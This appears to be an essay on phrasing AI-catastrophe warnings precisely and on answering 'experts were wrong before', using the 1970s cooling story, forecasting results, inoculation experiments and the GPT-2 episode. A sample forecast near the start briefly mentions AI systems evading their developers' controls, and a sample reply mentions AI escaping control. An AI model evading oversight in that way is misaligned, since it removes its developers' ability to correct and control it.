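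Admitting an error seems to do little harm to a scientist's reputation among people with no stake in the subject, but it doesn't stop opponents from citing the error. Stephen Schneider corrected his cooling calculation within three years, yet critics were still using it against climate science decades later, so a correction needs to be as easy to find as the mistake.

Some AI forecasters now grade their own predictions and publish the misses, as they did for the scenario *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers from its 2022 tournament. Overall, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which is another reason to publish a field's spread of opinion instead of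 one expert's view.

Forecasters who scored well on near-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than those who scored badly. A good short-term record shows that a forecaster is careful and honest, but so far it gives little help in choosing between an estimate of 1 percent and one of 20 percent.

### Rewriting "AI could soon destroy us"

The sentence "AI could soon destroy us" has no event that anyone could check, no date and no probability. An imaginary writer who accepts the 2026 panel's median estimates could replace it with this:

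> If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, I think there is a 10 percent chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If progress is slow, I think the chance is 2 percent. The median estimate for the first case on a 2026 expert panel was 10 percent. I will lower my estimate if outside inspectors find no AI system evading its developers' controls in 2029 and 2030, and raise it if they find several.

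In the cooling story, a few scientists made a prediction, the press amplified it, people stopped mentioning its conditions, and speakers used it to dismiss a different warning. Each addition to the wording makes one of these steps harder but has a drawback for the writer.

| Addition | Step it obstructs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Event: a tenth of humanity dies within five years | Reuse, because a different warning is visibly different | Less vivid than "destroy us" |
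| Probability: 10 percent | Amplification, because "will" contradicts the number | Readers may hear a 90 percent chance of safety |
| Date: 2100 | Reuse, because nobody can call it a failure in 2035 | Loses the urgency of "soon" |
| Condition: rapid progress by 2030 | Loss of conditions | Delays the main point |
| Share of experts: half gave 10 percent or more | A few people's prediction passing for a field's | Opponents can quote the other half |
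| What would change the writer's mind | Reuse, because the writer is committed to updating the forecast | Critics can hold the writer to it |

The order of the words also matters. James Schlesinger could end his quotation from the 1972 report just before "some 20,000 years from now" because the date came last. The rewritten warning puts the condition first and the date in the middle of the claim, so anyone who removes them has to make a visible cut.

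A precise definition also limits what forecasters can claim as a success. The 2026 panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released, but it could have counted under a vaguer prediction.

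The date 2100 is a weakness because few people who read the warning today will be alive to check it. The writer could add a nearer forecast from the same survey. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened at all, had one chance in four of happening by 2031. These figures imply a chance of about 15 percent by 2031. The result would come soon enough to count in the writer's record, but it would be weak evidence about the larger danger, because an accident that kills 50 people is very different from a catastrophe that kills 800 million.

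The rewritten version is about twenty times as long as the original, too long for a headline. Writers who leave the headline to someone else may lose most of the detail they added, so they should supply one, such as "Half of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid". This leaves out the definition and the slow case but keeps the other numbers and the condition. The press-release trial suggests that caution need not reduce coverage, but it dealt with health research, where the careful claim was only slightly weaker than the alternative. A careful claim about AI is much less dramatic than "AI could soon destroy us".

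Making a warning more precise can also reduce its support. The one-sentence statement of 2023 on extinction from AI contained no probability or date, which probably helped it attract signers who disagreed about both. Only people who roughly agreed with the estimate could sign a statement that put the risk at 10 percent by 2100. A vague statement may be better for a petition, provided nobody later presents it as a forecast.

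### When caution understates the danger

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013) that scientists are more likely to understate a danger than to exaggerate it. They found that the UN climate panel and others had underestimated at least some important effects of warming, such as sea level rise. They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint and dispassion, which leads them to demand stronger evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. A scientist afraid of being compared with the ice-age forecasters has another reason to understate a danger.

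Their evidence covers only some predictions. Projections of average global temperature turned out too high slightly more often than too low. For AI, the tournament scores support their argument, because the participants underestimated progress. Underestimating the speed of progress is not the same as underestimating the danger, but the expert panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid.

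Numbers can reduce this bias, because a scientist who would never write "AI will cause a catastrophe" may be willing to write "10 percent". Reporting only the median can make it worse. In the 1977 survey of climate experts, the median answer was little change, and readers could learn of the four panelists who came closest only because the survey published the whole spread of answers.

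## How to answer "they were wrong before"

Scientists can word a warning carefully and still be told that experts were wrong before. No controlled experiment seems to have tested an answer to the 1970s cooling claim, so advice on answering it has to draw on experiments about related claims, mostly the claim that climate scientists disagree about the cause of warming.

### Experiments on inoculation

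Inoculation, a term borrowed from vaccination, means warning people about a misleading argument and showing them a weak example of it before someone tries to persuade them with it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which 2,167 Americans estimated what percentage of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, saw one or more messages, and then estimated again. One message was a pie chart stating that 97 percent agree. Another was a real petition, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists, that denied there was any evidence that carbon dioxide would cause catastrophic warming.

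Before seeing the petition, some people read a short warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest disagreement. Others read the same warning and also learned that fewer than 1 percent of the signers had a background in climate science, and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls. The table gives the average change in people's estimates in percentage points.

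| Messages, in order | All participants | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| None (a word puzzle) | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| 97 percent | +19.7 | +23.0 |
| Petition | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| 97 percent, petition | −0.5 | −8.0 |
| 97 percent, short warning, petition | +6.5 | +6.9 |
| 97 percent, short and detailed warnings, petition | +12.7 | +10.8 |

The petition wiped out the gain from the pie chart. The short warning preserved a third of that gain, and the detailed warning preserved two-thirds. The six groups included only 390 Republicans, so the figures for Republicans are less certain. The messages had little effect on people's other beliefs about climate change, such as whether it is happening or how worrying it is.

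An inoculation can also explain a misleading technique without mentioning the claim that uses it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested this in the second of its two experiments, which had 392 participants. Some read about an old cigarette advertisement claiming support from 20,679 physicians, as an example of using "fake experts". Those who then read a petition disputing climate science estimated scientific agreement at 51.6 percent, compared with 44.5 percent for people who read only the petition and 54.5 percent for people who read neither. Averaged over all participants, the inoculation made no significant difference. It helped mainly strong supporters of free markets, whose acceptance of climate science the petition had lowered.

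In the first experiment, with 714 people, a news article that gave contrarians equal space lowered participants' estimates of scientific agreement from 68.9 to 63.5 percent. Explaining beforehand how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate brought the estimates back to 70 percent. Stating the 97 percent figure beforehand raised them to 86.1 percent, and adding the explanation did not raise them further.

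Messages about scientific agreement also raise people's estimates of that agreement outside the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared about 3,500 people who read such a message with about 3,500 who did not. The readers' estimates were almost half a standard deviation higher.

### Does inoculation make people doubt true claims?

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Inoculation lowered the credibility of false information by about a third of a standard deviation and improved people's ability to tell true from false by a fifth of a standard deviation. The second effect is small, and only 12 of the studies measured it. A later analysis of 40 studies, *Effects of Prebunking Interventions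 on Misinformation*, found almost the same short-term fall in the credibility of misleading content.

Someone who has learned to distrust everything will also rate false claims as less credible. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes a 2023 reanalysis of inoculation experiments, in which critics found that participants had become more skeptical of all news without getting better at telling true from false. A second group found the same in data it collected itself.

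Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos improved people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news without making them more skeptical in general. Stafford notes that these were the supporters' own experiments. By contrast, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people readier to call things false without improving their judgment, whereas paying people did improve it.

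The analyses pooled different experiments and kinds of training, which may explain part of the conflict. The possible side effect matters more for this argument than for most misinformation, because someone who says experts were wrong before is already inclined to discount experts in general. A lesson that spreads doubt could leave that person more convinced.

Adding a reminder that persuasive claims can be true may reduce the risk of cynicism. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught some of 749 American adults the persuasion tactics common in false claims and gave them this reminder. They believed true claims almost exactly as much as people who got no briefing. But overall they were only slightly better at telling true claims from false ones, and the difference was not statistically significant (0.15 standard deviations).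 They improved on unfamiliar topics but hardly at all on familiar ones, so this kind of briefing may do little for people who have heard the ice-age story for years.

How long inoculation lasts is uncertain because researchers usually measure its effect immediately, as they did in 35 of Lu and colleagues' 42 studies. A review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, cites one climate experiment in which the protection was still complete after a week. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* that follow-up messages make the protection last longer. Recognizing a technique in a test is also easier than noticing it while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) reported this problem in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation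 in a social media feed*.

### The closest test of a reply to the cooling claim

The website Skeptical Science has published a reply to the ice-age story for years. Cook, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested it and other replies from the site in *Quantifying the impact of Skeptical Science rebuttals in reducing climate misperceptions*, surveying visitors who reached the site from Google between November 2021 and July 2025. Each visitor rated a true or a false statement, read the reply, and rated the same statement again. For the ice-age reply, the false statement was that scientists had been wrong about an ice age and so couldn't be trusted now, which is almost word for word the argument from past false alarms.

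Across all the replies, 6,261 people finished the study. Agreement with false statements fell slightly, but so did agreement with true ones. Of those who began on the wrong side of the scale, 7.2 percent crossed to the correct side. The people with the most mistaken answers improved most, which the team found encouraging. But the study had no control group, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again.

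The field test doesn't show whether the ice-age reply works. The team discussed only the three best and three worst replies individually, and the ice-age reply was in neither group. Its text also changed during the test, as *At a glance* (Mason, 2023) announced a new introduction to it in February 2023.

The comparison of replies in Skeptical Science's *EGU2026* (2026) offers a hint about what makes a reply work. The best replies gave readers a clear fact to replace the false claim, while a weak reply to "it's cooling" offered little more than "it's warming". The team compared only six replies and called its search for causes "a bit of a guessing game", but the hint is useful for the ice-age story. A count of journal papers doesn't explain why someone remembers alarming magazine covers, so the reply also has to explain how a few scientists' forecasts became so well known.

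### A reply in four steps

These experiments and the history of the cooling story suggest this order for a reply:

1. Ask for the exact prediction, who made it, and its date.
2. Compare it with what the rest of the field thought at the time.
3. Concede whatever did fail.
4. Return to the evidence for the present warning.

No experiment has tested the order suggested here, which starts with a question. The Debunking Handbook, a guide by 22 researchers, recommends stating the fact, mentioning the myth, explaining the fallacy and then repeating the fact. That suits an article, whose readers may not know the myth. In conversation, the other person has already stated the claim, so a question is a better start. A question also keeps the subject from changing unnoticed, as it did when Kenneth Richard answered a count of forecasts with papers about past cooling.

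### The reply to the cooling claim

Most people who are asked for the prediction will probably mention *Newsweek* or "scientists" without naming a forecaster. Someone who knows more may name Reid Bryson, or Rasool and Schneider.

The second step needs careful wording, because Skeptical Science's statement that most climate research in the 1970s predicted warming is a little too strong. Only 62 percent of the papers in the 2008 survey pointed toward warming, and many of them made no dated prediction. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* used 63 percent agreement among scientists as its example of *low* agreement. Saying that only about one paper in ten pointed toward cooling is more accurate and probably more persuasive. Kirtley similarly points out that Peterson and colleagues found an emphasis on warming and never claimed a consensus for the whole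 period.

Next come the concessions. Bryson was wrong, magazines exaggerated, and in the early 1970s the field had not made up its mind. The last step can rely on outcomes as well as on today's agreement, because enough time has passed to compare old projections with thermometers. The whole reply might be:

> Do you mean the *Newsweek* article? It was right that the Northern Hemisphere had cooled since the 1940s. A few scientists wrongly expected the cooling to continue, and magazines liked that story. Only about one climate paper in ten from those years pointed toward cooling. Researchers have since checked seven temperature projections from the 1970s, and five matched the warming that followed.

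A listener might object that science could change its mind again. Stephen Schneider answered this in 2008, when he told Science News that climate scientists in the 1970s were just beginning to study trends and their causes, so new evidence was quite likely to overturn a hypothesis. He thought the chance of new evidence overturning global warming was now small. He was conceding that young fields make more mistakes, which makes his answer hard to use in defense of forecasts about AI.

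### The reply to "they said GPT-2 was too dangerous"

The first step works at least as well here, because the phrase came from a newspaper and OpenAI gave no date for the abuses it feared.

The second step is much weaker. Nobody polled AI researchers about GPT-2 in 2019, and those who commented in public disagreed. A reply can't cite a consensus on today's extinction warnings either, because researchers' estimates of the risk differ widely. Reporting this disagreement may make listeners less worried, since people's beliefs tend to depend on how much they think experts agree. No experiment seems to have tested this for AI, but a reply should report the disagreement either way.

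There is also more to concede. The fears about that model came to little, and some of the people who announced it later withheld another model at Anthropic. AI companies also sell what they warn about. The tobacco examples in the inoculation experiments teach people to be suspicious of experts who speak for a company with a product to sell, so anyone who learned that lesson well would be suspicious of AI companies too.

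For the last step, a speaker can point to tests by outsiders:

> In 2019, OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 for spam and fake news, and said it wasn't sure about holding the model back. There was little sign of misuse that year, so you're right that the worry was overdone for that model. Today's models are more capable. British government testers found that one of them could do most of a set of expert hacking exercises that no model could do before April 2025. Researchers disagree about whether AI could ever escape our control, and GPT-2 doesn't settle that question.

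This reply establishes less than the one about cooling. The hacking tests show that AI has become more capable, but they can't show that it will cause a catastrophe, whereas thermometers measured what the climate papers had predicted. The reply answers the claim that GPT-2 proves the new warnings wrong, but a listener who accepts it may still reasonably doubt those warnings.

### Who should answer, and when

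Journalists are well placed to correct their own stories because they gain little by admitting a mistake. But a correction doesn't reach everyone who repeats the story. Ted Cruz was still citing "The Cooling World" the year after Peter Gwynne published his second thoughts about it. Editors could attach a note to the archived article, where anyone looking it up to use in an argument would see it. Nobody seems to have measured how well that works.

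*Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) found that the credibility of a correction's source mattered only for people who had been inoculated first. They relied less on misinformation when a highly credible source corrected it. Choosing a trusted speaker may therefore help little if the audience has never heard how the misleading argument works.

The number of people who believe the ice-age story is a good reason to answer it, though it can sometimes be better not to. About a third of Americans believed it in the 2010 Yale survey. Two years earlier, the atmospheric scientist Alan Robock had told Science News that Peterson was "wasting his time" on the critics of global warming because there were only a few of them. Robock was counting the people who made the argument and left out those who believed it.

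The GPT-2 story is probably much less familiar outside the technology press, and a public rebuttal could introduce it to people who would otherwise never hear it. Before their experiment, van der Linden and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how familiar and how convincing they found six common claims, then used the claim that scored highest on both. Anyone planning a campaign could do the same. When a single person raises the claim, it makes sense to answer that person.

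Audiences who distrust the messenger need a different emphasis. In the experiment with the news article, the 97 percent message raised trust in climate scientists on average but lowered it among strong supporters of free markets. *Inoculation works and health advocacy backfires* reports both effects in its title, from a study of vaccine misinformation where political trust was low. For such audiences, it is probably better to leave out the agreement among scientists and spend longer on the concessions and on records they can check themselves. The choice of speaker matters too. On GPT-2, an outside critic of the headlines, such as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, would probably convince more skeptics than anyone from OpenAI.
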